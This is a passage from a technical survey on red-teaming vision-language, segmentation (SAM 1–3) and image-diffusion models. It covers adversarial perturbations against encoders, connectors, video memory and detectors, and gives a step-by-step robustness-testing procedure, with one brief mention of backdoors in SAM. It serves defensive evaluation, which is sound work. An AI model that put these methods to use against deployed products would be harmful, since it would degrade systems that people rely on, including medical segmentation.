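I expect this problem to affect the targeted results less, since a judge rarely mistakes a dog for a lamp.

The opposite problem arises there, because a low rate may reflect a weak attack. Phi-3.5-Vision looks robust at about 2 per cent, but its rate didn't rise when the budget quadrupled. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a flat rate often means that the search has stalled. One possible reason is that the paper's pseudocode steps along the raw gradient, while the method named in its text uses only the gradient's sign. If the encoder's gradients are small, raw-gradient steps would be too small to use the extra budget. Until someone repeats the test with more steps and another loss, Phi's resistance to targeted attacks is unconfirmed.

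### Looking inside the encoder

An attack can also target the encoder's internal calculations. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this to find universal perturbations, each a single pattern that works as an attack on any picture it is added to. They learned each pattern from 200,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

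In each attention layer, the encoder computes a query, a key and a value for every patch, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares one patch's query with the other patches' keys to decide how much weight each of them gets, then uses those weights to mix the patches' values, which carry the content. Kim and colleagues computed a separate perturbation against each of these parts in the early, middle and late layers. They measured how much each perturbation changed the backbone's internal state just before the backbone began to answer, and how often it changed the answer. The table gives success rates for naming the main object in a picture.

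| Part under attack | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, middle layers | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| Queries, middle layers | 35.8% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Keys, middle layers | 48.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Values, middle layers | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Values, all layers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

The paper concludes that the weakness lies in the attention values of the middle layers. The evidence is strong for LLaVA-1.5, where attacking those values cut the cosine similarity between the backbone's clean and disturbed states to 0.41, while no other target brought it below 0.75. On InstructBLIP, however, queries, keys and values in the middle layers all gave about 0.73, and on Qwen2.5-VL the differences were also small. For those two models, the choice of layer mattered more than the choice between queries, keys and values.

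In the bottom row, the attack on the values in all layers succeeded only 21.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, although it has the same budget as the attack on the middle layers and could in principle find the same pattern. Its loss averages over every layer, and the search evidently found changes that move the average without changing the answer. Attacking the encoder's final output did little better. In the paper's main experiment, a universal perturbation of that kind changed 26.9 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's answers, compared with 96.1 per cent for the pattern aimed at middle-layer values. A tester who tried only the final output would have concluded that LLaVA-1.5 is fairly safe from universal perturbations.

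This is consistent with the results of Mei and colleagues. They attacked the final patch tokens with great success, but they computed a new perturbation for each picture, and a single pattern that must work on every picture is harder to find. Such a pattern is also more useful to an attacker, who can compute it once, in about three hours according to Kim and colleagues, and then add it to any picture. One pattern computed on the encoder EVA-CLIP worked against both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which share that encoder but have different backbones.

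The kind of damage varied too. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 80.0 to 0.3, far below the accuracy of guessing "yes" or "no", because the model often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. InstructBLIP's fell from 75.6 to 46.8. Fluent wrong answers may do more harm than gibberish, even though they lower the score less, because an operator would soon notice gibberish.

### What an attack on the connector adds

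LLaVA's connector handles each patch token separately, but BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use a more elaborate connector called a Q-Former. It has 32 learned queries, each of which gathers information from all the patch tokens, and passes only the 32 results towards the backbone. This compresses the image so heavily that some changes in the patch tokens must leave the output almost the same, so Proposition 1 gives no guarantee. In practice, the compression hasn't protected these models from encoder attacks, as Silva and colleagues' result on BLIP-2 showed.

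Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, tested whether computing the attack through a Q-Former makes it stronger. Developers train a Q-Former in two stages, first on pictures and captions alone and then together with a particular language model. The attack uses a copy from the end of the first stage. It steers the Q-Former's 32 outputs towards a target caption and away from the original one, and also applies the usual loss on the encoder. They call this a black-box attack, but the attacker has the victim's vision encoder, so it is gray-box in the sense used here.

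All the attacks in the table used the victim's own encoder, a budget of 8/255 and 200 steps. The rates are the share of attacks that made the model describe the target caption's content, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Connector | Best encoder-level attack | With the Q-Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8% | 87.2% |
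| LLaVA | linear | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | linear | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The largest gains were on models that also have a Q-Former, as one would expect if the attack exploits something specific to that design. But the gain of about six points on LLaVA-NeXT suggests that part of the benefit is more general. The Q-Former was trained on many captions, and the attack also uses its ability to generate text, so it gives the search more information about what the target caption should look like.

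A second version of the attack changes one detail of the picture's meaning and leaves the rest alone. It picks the three Q-Former query outputs closest to the target text and penalises changes in the other 29. Cao and colleagues tested it on 1,065 pictures, each with one question the attacker wanted answered wrongly and one unrelated question. On BLIP-2, the strongest encoder-level attack produced the chosen wrong answer 81.7 per cent of the time, but accuracy on the unrelated questions was only 60.9 per cent. The Q-Former version raised these figures to 83.3 and 85.2 per cent. Targeting the connector therefore added little to the success rate but did much less damage to unrelated answers, so a few unrelated questions would not expose such an attack. The weight α needs to be 1 in a reimplementation, because the value of 0 given in the paper's experimental section would, by the paper's own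 formula, switch off the Q-Former loss.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder can't use its connector either. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues try to build a substitute for the connector. They train a matrix that reduces CLIP's image and caption encodings from 768 numbers each to 676, while keeping as much as possible of what the two have in common. The attack then pushes the reduced image encoding away from that of the correct caption. It also suppresses the strongest patterns of variation between patches in layers 12 to 17 of CLIP, close to the layers 14 to 17 that Kim and colleagues chose for the same family of encoder.

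The attacker's encoder differed from those of all seven victim models. GPT-4o scored captions from 0 to 100 for agreement in meaning. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack reduced the average caption score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 80.5 to 26.9, while the best of three earlier attacks reduced it to 47.2. For InternVL3-8B, which was trained on a mix of pictures and text throughout, the score fell from 79.8 to 27.2, compared with 43.0 under the best earlier attack. Question-answering accuracy fell less, from 81.0 to 52.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

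These are strong results for an attacker with so little knowledge, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the substitute connector. The new attack also suppresses patterns inside the encoder, uses the correct captions and varies the picture during the search with a borrowed method. The earlier attacks aim for a particular wrong caption, which is harder than causing any error. Li and colleagues also trained the matrix on the same portion of COCO from which they drew the test pictures, so an attacker with unfamiliar pictures might do worse. A matrix that shortens CLIP's summary encodings is only loosely similar to a real connector, which works on patch tokens. A tester who has the product's actual connector can compute the attack through it, which is simpler and more faithful.

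None of these attacks change the connector's weights. An attacker who can change them has other options, which make it necessary to check where the weights file came from.

### The test as a procedure

1. Load the exact encoder weights that the product uses, along with its preprocessing code, and find out which layer and which tokens the connector reads. Zini and colleagues had to adapt their code to each model because the models expose these features in different ways.
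2. Choose at least 500 pictures of the kind the product will receive, and use the same ones for the clean and attacked scores. With 500 pictures, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.
3. Run the attack at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then once at a very large budget such as 64/255, where almost any model should fail.
4. Start from a little random noise, take 100 steps of 1/255, and minimise the cosine similarity of the patch tokens. Repeat with the attention loss from Silva and colleagues and with a loss on the middle-layer values, and keep the most damaging result for each picture.
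5. If the connector is available, compute a further attack on its output.
6. Save each altered picture in a lossless format and send it through the complete product. Record the cosine similarity after the encoder, the similarity after the connector, and the final answer.
7. Attack the whole model on a smaller sample, if its weights are available, to see how much the encoder-only test misses.

The results mean little without controls. The simplest control is to ask the model about each clean picture twice and score the second answer as if it came from an attack. When Kim and colleagues did this, 42.5 per cent of MiniGPT-4's answers and 9.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's counted as successful attacks by their strictest threshold for naming objects, although the pictures were unaltered. Setting the model to give the same answer every time removes this variation, but the tester should then also check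 the judge on pairs of differently worded answers that mean the same thing.

Another control is random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. This noise is at least as large as any perturbation the attack may use, so if it does similar damage, the model is sensitive to noise in general. A stricter control adds the perturbation computed for one image to a different image. This keeps the perturbation's texture but removes its fit to the image, so the difference in damage shows how much that fit contributes.

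### Signs of a badly run test

If a model withstands the very large budget in step 3, the tester should suspect a fault in the attack. The usual causes are a gradient that is zero at the starting point, a preprocessing step that blocks the gradient, or a loss on tokens that the connector doesn't read. The similarity after the encoder helps to locate the fault. If it stays near 1, the search has failed, and the test hasn't yet measured the model's robustness. If it falls sharply but the answer stays correct, the later components may be robust to the change.

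Testers should check the number of attack steps separately. Mei and colleagues found that 10 steps already cut scores by 84.4 per cent and that 50 steps cut them nearly as much as 100. If another model's scores are still falling between 100 and 200 steps, the test has stopped too early.

A vulnerable model can look safe if the encoder under test differs from the one in the product, as happened with the mPLUG-Owl2 perturbations and LLaVA. The file format can have the same effect. When Kim and colleagues saved their altered images as JPEG files at quality 90, which is light compression, the attack's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 96.1 to 49.3 per cent. The lower figure is fair for that attack if the product itself compresses uploads, but it is an error if the tester's own script compressed the images by accident.

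An attack can also raise a model's caption score while making its captions less accurate. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, one of the earlier attacks raised the CIDEr score of MiniCPM-o-2.6 from 47.6 to 57.8, while GPT-4o's rating of the captions' meaning fell from 79.6 to 61.3. A model whose captions are wordier than the human ones starts with a low CIDEr score, which can rise if its captions become plainer, even if they describe the image wrongly. For such models, the tester should read a sample of the answers and use a measure of meaning alongside CIDEr.

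## Testing segmentation models part by part

Meta has released three generations of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), and each new one added components for testers to check. The first SAM works on still images and returns a mask for a click or a box. SAM 2 added a memory of earlier frames so it can follow an object through a video. SAM 3 added a detector, so a user can type "mug" and get a mask for every mug in the scene.

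### Why attackers moved to the image encoder

The first attacks on SAM fixed one prompt, such as a click on a mug, and searched for an image perturbation that corrupted the resulting mask. But the user chooses the prompt, usually after the attacker has supplied the image, and a perturbation built for a click may have little effect if the user draws a box instead.

*Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this limits the attacker. It counts an attack as successful only if the new mask's overlap with the original (intersection over union) falls below 0.5 under both a point prompt and a box prompt. The table gives success rates at 16/255 on three collections of photographs, the last of which is SAM's training data.

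| Victim | Attack built for | COCO | VOC | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | point prompts | 11.4% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| SAM | box prompts | 35.7% | 44.4% | 44.5% |
| SAM | both, through the encoder | 60.2% | 62.9% | 75.6% |
| SAM 2 | point prompts | 5.9% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| SAM 2 | box prompts | 18.5% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| SAM 2 | both, through the encoder | 32.8% | 34.4% | 36.9% |

The attack that works for both point and box prompts distorts the encoder's output, which has many channels, each holding one number for every cell of the grid. To choose which channels to distort, Long and colleagues set each one to zero in turn and measured how much the mask changed, first with a point and then with a box. The attack distorts only the channels that ranked in the top five for both prompts.

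This works because SAM computes a grid before it uses any prompt, then reuses that grid for every prompt. An encoder-only attack goes further and ignores prompts altogether, so the attacker doesn't need to guess where the user will click.

### Models fine-tuned from SAM

The encoder is also the part that other developers reuse. They typically fine-tune it for their own task and train a new mask decoder from scratch, so an attacker who has only the public SAM shares only the encoder's starting weights with the victim. Xia and colleagues tested this case in 2024. Their attacker had the public encoder and the image to be altered, but not the victim's weights, training data or task. The perturbation budget was 10/255, and the search took ten steps.

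| Victim's task | Score | Clean | Ordinary encoder attack | Attack by Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | Dice (higher is better) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| Shadows | balanced error, % (lower is better) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Camouflaged animals | structural similarity (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Dice is twice the number of pixels two masks share, divided by the total number of pixels in both, given here as a percentage. Two masks of 1,000 pixels that share 800 would score 80, so a score of 5.2 means the model essentially failed to segment the organs. The attacks did less damage to shadow detection. Balanced error averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, and random guessing gives 50. Even under the strongest attack in the table, the model still classified about seven in eight pixels correctly, averaged across the two classes.

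Xia and colleagues explain the partial success of the ordinary attack by writing each layer of the fine-tuned encoder as the original layer plus a change:

$$y^{i} = f^{i}(y^{i-1}) + h^{i}(y^{i-1})$$

Here *f* is the public layer and *h* is what fine-tuning added. The attacker knows *f* but not *h*, so the gradient they compute points in a somewhat wrong direction. On the CT scans and the shadow images, an ordinary perturbation moved the public encoder's output much further than the fine-tuned encoder's. On the photographs of camouflaged animals, which resemble SAM's own training pictures, it moved both outputs almost equally far, and the ordinary attack did nearly as much damage as the new one.

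The remedy is to make the perturbation less dependent on the exact weights. The search maximises the change in the encoder's final output plus randomly weighted changes in the outputs of earlier layers, to simulate the uncertainty about *h*. Adding this loss to the ordinary attack cut the CT score from 40.8 to 6.3. A universal starting pattern learned from 20,000 pictures cut it only to 37.5 when used alone. For a medical product, a tester short of time can leave out the starting pattern without weakening the attack much.

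Fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place. Ordinary training on clean CT scans rewards *h* for finding organs, regardless of how the encoder responds to altered pixels. Fine-tuning also often makes only small changes to the model. The medical model kept the original weights frozen and trained small matrices added to them, while the other two used small extra layers.

An attack built using only a public encoder can still work after developers retrain every weight, as Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. Their attack also has a budget of 10/255, and they tested it on models whose encoders were left unchanged, adapted with extra layers or retrained in full. SAM-Road, which traces road networks in satellite images, has a fully retrained encoder. It found 67.9 per cent of the roads in clean images and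 20.0 per cent in altered ones. For Grounded SAM, which pairs the original SAM with a separate detector that finds objects from text, average precision fell from 51.3 to 28.9. Average precision measures how well a model finds every object and how accurately it outlines them. The smaller fall may reflect the separate detector, which has its own encoder.

The method replaces the 20,000 pictures with 40 from SAM's training data. The search pushes the altered picture's features away from those of the original and towards the average of the 40. The method then builds a region of harmful pictures instead of a single one. The region's corners are altered versions of the same picture, and the region contains every weighted average of them. The search is designed to make the region as large as possible while keeping it harmful. A picture drawn from inside a large harmful region is more likely to remain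 harmful after fine-tuning shifts the region's edges.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the 40 pictures. On shadows, the balanced error was about 6 without them and 11.5 with them, and shuffling and rotating patches as well raised it to 13.2. The claimed 12.7 per cent improvement over earlier work is a relative figure for SAM-Road, where recall was 23.0 under the method by Xia and colleagues and 20.0 under the new method. Some of that difference may be due to extra computation, since the new method optimises about 16 versions of each picture for ten steps each.

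Qin and colleagues also tried an attack computed through the whole of the public SAM, decoder included. It was the weakest of those they tested, leaving SAM-Road with a recall of 47.1, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary encoder attack. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes sense because SAM-Road doesn't use SAM's decoder. For a fine-tuned product, then, the public encoder makes a better attack model than the complete public SAM. (All these attacks leave the weights alone, but a tampered copy is a danger too, and *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports success rates of more than 90 per cent for backdoors in SAM.)

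### SAM 2 and the effect of memory

In SAM 2, a user can select an object, such as a mug, by clicking on it in the first frame of a video. For each later frame, the model combines the encoder's output for that frame with the stored click and with a memory bank of features from several earlier frames. If someone alters one frame, the model still uses intact features from memory alongside the damaged ones, which may limit the effect of the attack.

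Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that attacks designed for still images work much less well on SAM 2 than on the original SAM. One of them, DarkSAM, cut the original SAM's score by 98 per cent at 10/255 but SAM 2's by only 22 per cent. To find out why, they computed a perturbation on the first frame alone and added it to every later frame. This did little to degrade the masks, even at 32/255. Altering a single frame in the middle of a video also had little effect. But when they disturbed the features of past frames in the memory bank, the mask for the current frame became visibly worse. This is the most direct evidence that the memory is itself a target, although it rests on illustrated examples rather than a measured average.

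Memory can't fully explain why attacks succeed less often on SAM 2 than on SAM. Long and colleagues report success rates about half as high for SAM 2 as for SAM on COCO, VOC and SA-1B, which contain still photographs and so provide no earlier frames for the memory to use. SAM 2's different encoder and more varied training data may also contribute. A tester who sees an attack fail on video should run it on single frames before attributing the failure to memory.

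In response, Zhou and colleagues built UAP-SAM2, an attack that applies one universal perturbation to every frame of every video. The perturbation makes the model label the object's pixels as background, moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame, and makes each altered frame's features differ as much as possible from those of the previous frame. This last effect increases the mismatch between the current frame and the memory as the video goes on. The search for the perturbation also divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the attack doesn't depend on one click.

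An attack designed for SAM 2 reduced the mean overlap on three video datasets to 37.0, 42.5 and 33.7 per cent, using the smallest SAM 2 model, point prompts and a perturbation budget of 10/255. With DarkSAM, the mean overlap was 67.5, 57.0 and 52.0 per cent. Clean scores averaged above 76 per cent across the experiments. SAM 2 is therefore vulnerable to an attack designed for it, but a good part of the mask often remains correct.

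Zhou and colleagues say that their method consistently does more damage on video than on still images. Their table supports this for the universal perturbation, which led to lower scores on video in five of six combinations of model and prompt type. But when they computed a separate perturbation for each input, scores were higher on video in five of the six. Memory may therefore still offer some protection when the perturbation changes from frame to frame, so a tester should try both versions.

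Testers should use the inventory to choose which frames to alter. Altering every frame is a fair test for an attacker who controls a whole video file, but it will exaggerate the risk from someone who can insert only a single picture into a stream.

### SAM 3 and the detector

SAM 3 has three main parts. An image encoder processes each frame once and passes its features to both a detector and a tracker. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe the detector as a set of learned queries, each of which proposes one object with a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the prompt. A separate part of the detector, the presence token, looks at the whole frame and judges only whether the named thing is there at all. The final score of each candidate is the product of the two probabilities:

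$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

where *ℓᵢ* is the raw match score of candidate *i*, *p* is the raw presence score, and *σ* converts each into a probability.

Suppose a candidate mask of the mug has a match probability of 0.9 and the presence probability is 0.95. The product is about 0.86, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the user sees the mask. If a perturbation lowers only the presence probability to 0.5, the product falls to 0.45 and the mask disappears, although its outline is still accurate. Every other mug in the frame disappears too, because each candidate's match probability is multiplied by the same presence probability, so no product can exceed 0.5.

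The tracker works much like SAM 2 and has its own memory bank, but it also depends on the detector. SAM 3 suppresses a tracked mask if the detector has confirmed it too rarely in recent frames. It also periodically replaces the tracker's masks with confident detections to correct mistakes that build up. If the detector stops finding the mug, its detections can no longer confirm or correct the tracker's mask.

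*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) describes AdvPCS, an attack that targets this dependence. The attacker has the public weights of SAM 3 and computes one perturbation, of at most 10/255, for all frames of all videos. The main losses push both the presence probability and the candidates' match probabilities towards 1 per cent. Another loss makes the tracker's memory change differently from how it would over a clean video. At each stage, the search uses the wording, point or box to which the detector still responds most strongly, on the assumption that a perturbation that defeats the hardest prompts will also defeat easier ones.

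The mean overlap, averaged over SAM 3, its update SAM 3.1 and the smaller EfficientSAM3, fell from 70.2 to 4.6 per cent with text prompts on video from SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM 3. It fell less with box prompts on YouTube video, from 77.9 to 37.3 per cent. The next table shows the results for SAM 3 alone.

| Prompt | Video dataset | Clean overlap | Attacked overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SA-CO | 68.5% | 0.0% |
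| One point | YouTube | 85.3% | 6.3% |
| One point | MOSE | 69.1% | 8.2% |
| One point | DAVIS | 69.7% | 7.9% |
| Box | YouTube | 88.3% | 39.6% |
| Box | MOSE | 75.2% | 25.2% |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.1% | 41.1% |

The text result comes from the dataset that supplied the perturbation's training videos, and the other results do not, so the gap between text and boxes may partly reflect a difference between datasets. The comparison of points with boxes is cleaner. A box gives the model the object's location and approximate size, so the detector has less to work out. Extra points help for the same reason. Average overlap under attack rose from 7.5 per cent with one point to 20.6 per cent with four. An operator whose users can draw boxes gets modest protection at no cost, but this doesn't help a product that takes only text.

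### Does an encoder test understate the risk?

Before building AdvPCS, Zhou and colleagues ran three older attacks on SAM 3 and found that mask overlap fell together with the detector's confidence that the object was present. This suggests that measuring how far the encoder's features have moved is not enough, because shifts of the same size may leave the presence probability high or take it below the cut-off. An encoder-only attack also doesn't target the shifts the detector is most sensitive to, so it can miss damage that an attacker with access to the whole model would find.

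However, three attacks are a small sample, and the encoder feeds both the detector and the tracker. Damage to the encoder could therefore lower the confidence and degrade the masks without one causing the other.

In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (August 2026), Wang, Zhang and Yang computed universal perturbations at 8/255 and tested them on still images from five datasets. They adapted the encoder attack by Xia and colleagues as one of the comparisons.

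| What the attack targeted | Average precision of masks |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.4 |
| Presence probability alone | 57.3 |
| Match probabilities alone | 37.5 |
| Encoder features, by the method of Xia and colleagues | 21.8 |
| Features, final scores and mask shapes together | 18.7 |

Here the encoder attack caused most of the damage, and adding the detector's scores and the mask shapes as targets reduced performance by only another three points. The gap was wider in the AdvPCS experiments, where UAP-SAM2, which works mainly on encoder features, left SAM 3 with an average overlap of 29.8 per cent on video, compared with 18.3 per cent for AdvPCS. Testing only the encoder can understate the risk, but on this evidence it wouldn't make a vulnerable SAM 3 look safe.

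A presence probability near zero would remove every mask, so the score of 57.3 suggests that the search failed to lower it. The training may have been too short, with one pass over 100 pictures and two updates for each. The results for UAP-SAM2 also suggest that training length matters. Wang and colleagues found that it barely harmed SAM 3, with average precision falling only to 56.8, while in the experiments with AdvPCS it cut the overlap under text prompts to 1.2 per cent. The two studies used different datasets, scores and budgets, but the most likely reason for the large difference seems to be that the second trained its perturbations for longer, with 15 passes over 1,500 frames. A tester who copied the shorter schedule could easily conclude that a model is robust when the attack was undertrained.

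The attacks in both studies are meant to make the model miss objects. Wang and colleagues exclude the opposite error, in which the detector reports a mug that isn't there. This error could be serious on video, because SAM 3 uses confident detections to overwrite the tracker's masks, so a false detection in one frame might spread to later ones. A tester should include prompts for absent objects, even though neither paper provides an attack to copy.

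### Defences tried so far

The experiments with UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS each tested two simple defences. One is to prune the model, which means removing some of its weights, because a simpler network might be less sensitive to the perturbation. The other is to mask the perturbation by adding a visible distortion to the picture, such as spatter or oversaturated colour. Neither defence helped. Under the strongest distortions, SAM 3's overlap on clean SA-CO images fell from about 70 to about 40 per cent, while its overlap on attacked images stayed below 15. Pruning 60 per cent of the weights reduced the overlap on clean images to below 5 per cent, so the model barely worked even without an attack.

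Spatter and saturation are weak candidates, though, because they imitate bad filming conditions and don't remove fine patterns. Light JPEG compression, which roughly halved the success of one universal perturbation against LLaVA-1.5, would have been a fairer test. Wang and colleagues report that combining the results of several prompts, fine-tuning the model's output layers and smoothing results over time each gave only limited recovery.

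Long and colleagues got the best results by adversarially fine-tuning a tiny part of the original SAM. They chose the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, which have about 600,000 weights, and split each layer's weight matrix into directions and the singular values that scale them. They kept the directions fixed and retrained only the 512 singular values on altered pictures from VOC.

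| Dataset | Under the encoder attack, before and after | Clean with a box, before and after | Clean with a point, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 → 35.0 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 53.5 → 71.3 |
| COCO | 5.9 → 29.6 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 38.1 → 54.8 |
| SA-1B | 8.1 → 36.0 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 32.0 → 28.7 |

The scores are mean overlap in per cent. Going from 6.4 to 35.0 is a large gain for 512 numbers, but a mask with 35 per cent overlap is still of little use. Scores on clean images also fall more than the paper's summary suggests, by 20 points for box prompts on SA-1B. The gains for point prompts probably have little to do with robustness. A single point is ambiguous, and retraining on VOC may have biased the model towards whole objects, which are what VOC and COCO label.

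Retraining more weights made the results worse. A version that adapted almost all of SAM's 94 million parameters scored only 8.7 under the same attack on VOC, and its clean score with a box prompt fell to 38.2. Long and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, so the choice of layer seems to matter more than the number of weights retrained.

The evaluation appears to use a fixed set of altered pictures, computed on the original SAM. This fairly tests the defence against an attacker who has only the public encoder, the case Xia and colleagues studied. An attacker who obtained the retrained weights could compute new perturbations against them, and the reported gains don't show how well the defence would work against those.

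### What to test in each component

For all of these tests, the tester should score the final masks and report each type of prompt separately.

| Component | Found in | What to try | What to record besides the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | all three models | An encoder-only attack from the public weights; for a fine-tuned product, also the loss that allows for unknown changes in the weights | How far the features move in the public encoder and in the product's own |
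| Prompt encoder and mask decoder | all three models | The same altered picture with points, boxes and, for SAM 3, wordings that the search did not use | The best and worst score for each type of prompt |
| Memory | SAM 2 and SAM 3 | Altering the first frame only, one later frame only, several past frames with a clean current frame, and every frame | The score for each frame, and how many clean frames it takes to recover |
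| Detector | SAM 3 | A long attack on the features and final scores together; prompts for objects that are absent | The presence probability, the match probabilities, and well-shaped masks that fall below the cut-off |
| Tracker | SAM 3 | Altering the frames in which detections replace the tracker's masks | Suppressed masks, swapped identities, and false detections that persist |

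## Finding the weak component of an image generator

Much of the research on attacking image generators aims to protect pictures. Someone who posts a portrait may fear that a stranger will place its subject in a fabricated scene, and an illustrator may fear that someone will train a model to copy their style. The owner of a picture can add a perturbation before posting it, so that any edit made with a generator such as Stable Diffusion comes out spoiled. In this research, the attacker is the picture's owner, and the adversary is the imitator who feeds the picture to the model.

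The owner of a picture has to perturb it before publishing it and can't take it back afterward, while an imitator can later compress it, clean it or retrain a model on it. A perturbation can therefore expose a real weakness in a generator and still protect the picture poorly. But the owner and an assessor both have to find out where the generator is weakest.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, part by part

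Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, attacked eight parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn. For each part *m*, they searched for the pixel change that moved its output furthest from its output on the clean picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| f^m(x+\delta,\,p) - f^m(x,\,p) \big\|_2$$

Here *p* is the prompt that describes the edit. The test used 100 photographs with five prompts each, a budget of 0.1 and 15 search steps. The CLIP score in the table measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt. PSNR compares the edit of the altered photograph with the edit of the original, and a lower value means a bigger difference.

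| Part under attack | Stage | CLIP score | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.74 | identical |
| None, random noise added | | 34.18 | 15.49 |
| Image encoder | encoding | 33.82 | 15.58 |
| Quantization layer | encoding | 34.54 | 16.19 |
| ResNet blocks | denoising | 29.89 | 11.82 |
| Self-attention | denoising | 32.37 | 14.91 |
| Cross-attention | denoising | 34.48 | 16.22 |
| Feed-forward layers | denoising | 31.72 | 13.49 |
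| Post-quantization layer | decoding | 33.17 | 13.39 |
| Decoder | decoding | 34.14 | 15.05 |

Random noise, the baseline, lowered the CLIP score by 0.56. Attacking the ResNet blocks, the convolutional layers inside the denoiser, lowered it by 4.85. Attacking the encoder lowered it by only 0.92 and changed the picture slightly less than noise did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the denoiser, and its ResNet blocks in particular, is the most vulnerable part.

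The decoder row is a reason to doubt this ranking. The decoder's output is the finished picture, so an attack on it directly maximises the change in the finished picture, which is also what PSNR measures. No other attack with the same budget should do better on that measure, yet the attack on the ResNet blocks did much better. The search through the decoder must have stopped well short of its best result. (The attack simulated 15 denoising steps and the test ran 100, which may account for some of the gap.)

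The encoder's score may be low for a similar reason. With steps of 0.01, a pixel needs ten of the 15 steps to reach its limit. So the table ranks eight losses by how much damage a short search did with each, which may not match how weak the components are.

The ranking also changed with the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacking the decoding stage lowered the CLIP score slightly more than attacking the denoiser. On the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which redraws only part of a picture, attacking the encoder lowered it the most.

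### The opposite finding

Later the same year, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* that the encoder is weak and the denoiser robust. They examined three existing protections and found that, on a common scale, the latent could change about ten times as much as the pixels. They then passed the altered pictures through the encoder and decoder, skipping the denoiser. The results had the same blurs and false colours as the full edits, so the damage was already in the latent.

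Xue and colleagues next perturbed the latent directly instead of the pixels, with a perturbation budget nearly ten times the pixel budget. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. An attack also failed on a diffusion model that works on pixels and so has no encoder. They suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input makes the denoiser hard to fool.

Their most practical evidence comes from the gradient. An owner who tries to increase the denoiser's error has to compute

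$$\nabla_x L \;\propto\; (\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)\;\cdot\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\;\cdot\;\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}$$

The first factor is the denoiser's error in predicting the noise. The second is how strongly its prediction responds to the noisy latent *z_t*, and the third is how strongly that latent responds to the pixels. Xue and colleagues left out the second factor, which cut the time per picture from about 65 seconds to 30 and halved memory use.

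The shortened gradient protected pictures almost as well as the full one. Protection was measured with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is zero when they match, so a higher score here means more spoiled edits. At the mildest edit setting, FID was 62 for unprotected pictures, 252 with the full gradient and 243 with the shortened one. Most of the attack's effect evidently comes from the encoder's sensitivity to pixels.

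### Where the change enters and what is scored

Zhang and colleagues changed the image, comparing *f(e(x + δ))* with *f(e(x))*, where *e* is the encoder and *f* is the part of the denoiser under attack. The latent attack by Xue and colleagues changed the encoder's output, comparing *f(e(x) + η)* with *f(e(x))*. A pixel change aimed at the ResNet blocks must pass through the encoder, so the ResNet row tests the encoder and the denoiser together. It shows that the blocks' output is a good target, but not whether the denoiser would fail if the encoder were robust.

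| Experiment | Where the change enters | What the loss measures | Damage to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet blocks | pixels | features inside the denoiser | large |
| Zhang and colleagues, encoder | pixels | encoder output | about the same as noise |
| Xue and colleagues, encoder | pixels | encoder output | large |
| Xue and colleagues, latent | latent | denoiser's error | small |
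| Yang and colleagues, latent | latent | denoiser's error | small |

The last row comes from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which is about imitators who fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a few pictures of one person. The researchers applied an existing attack on this process to the latents instead of the pixels, then fine-tuned the model on the altered latents. The model's pictures differed little from images decoded directly from those latents. The experiment was small, but it supports the view that these attacks are much weaker without gradients from the encoder.

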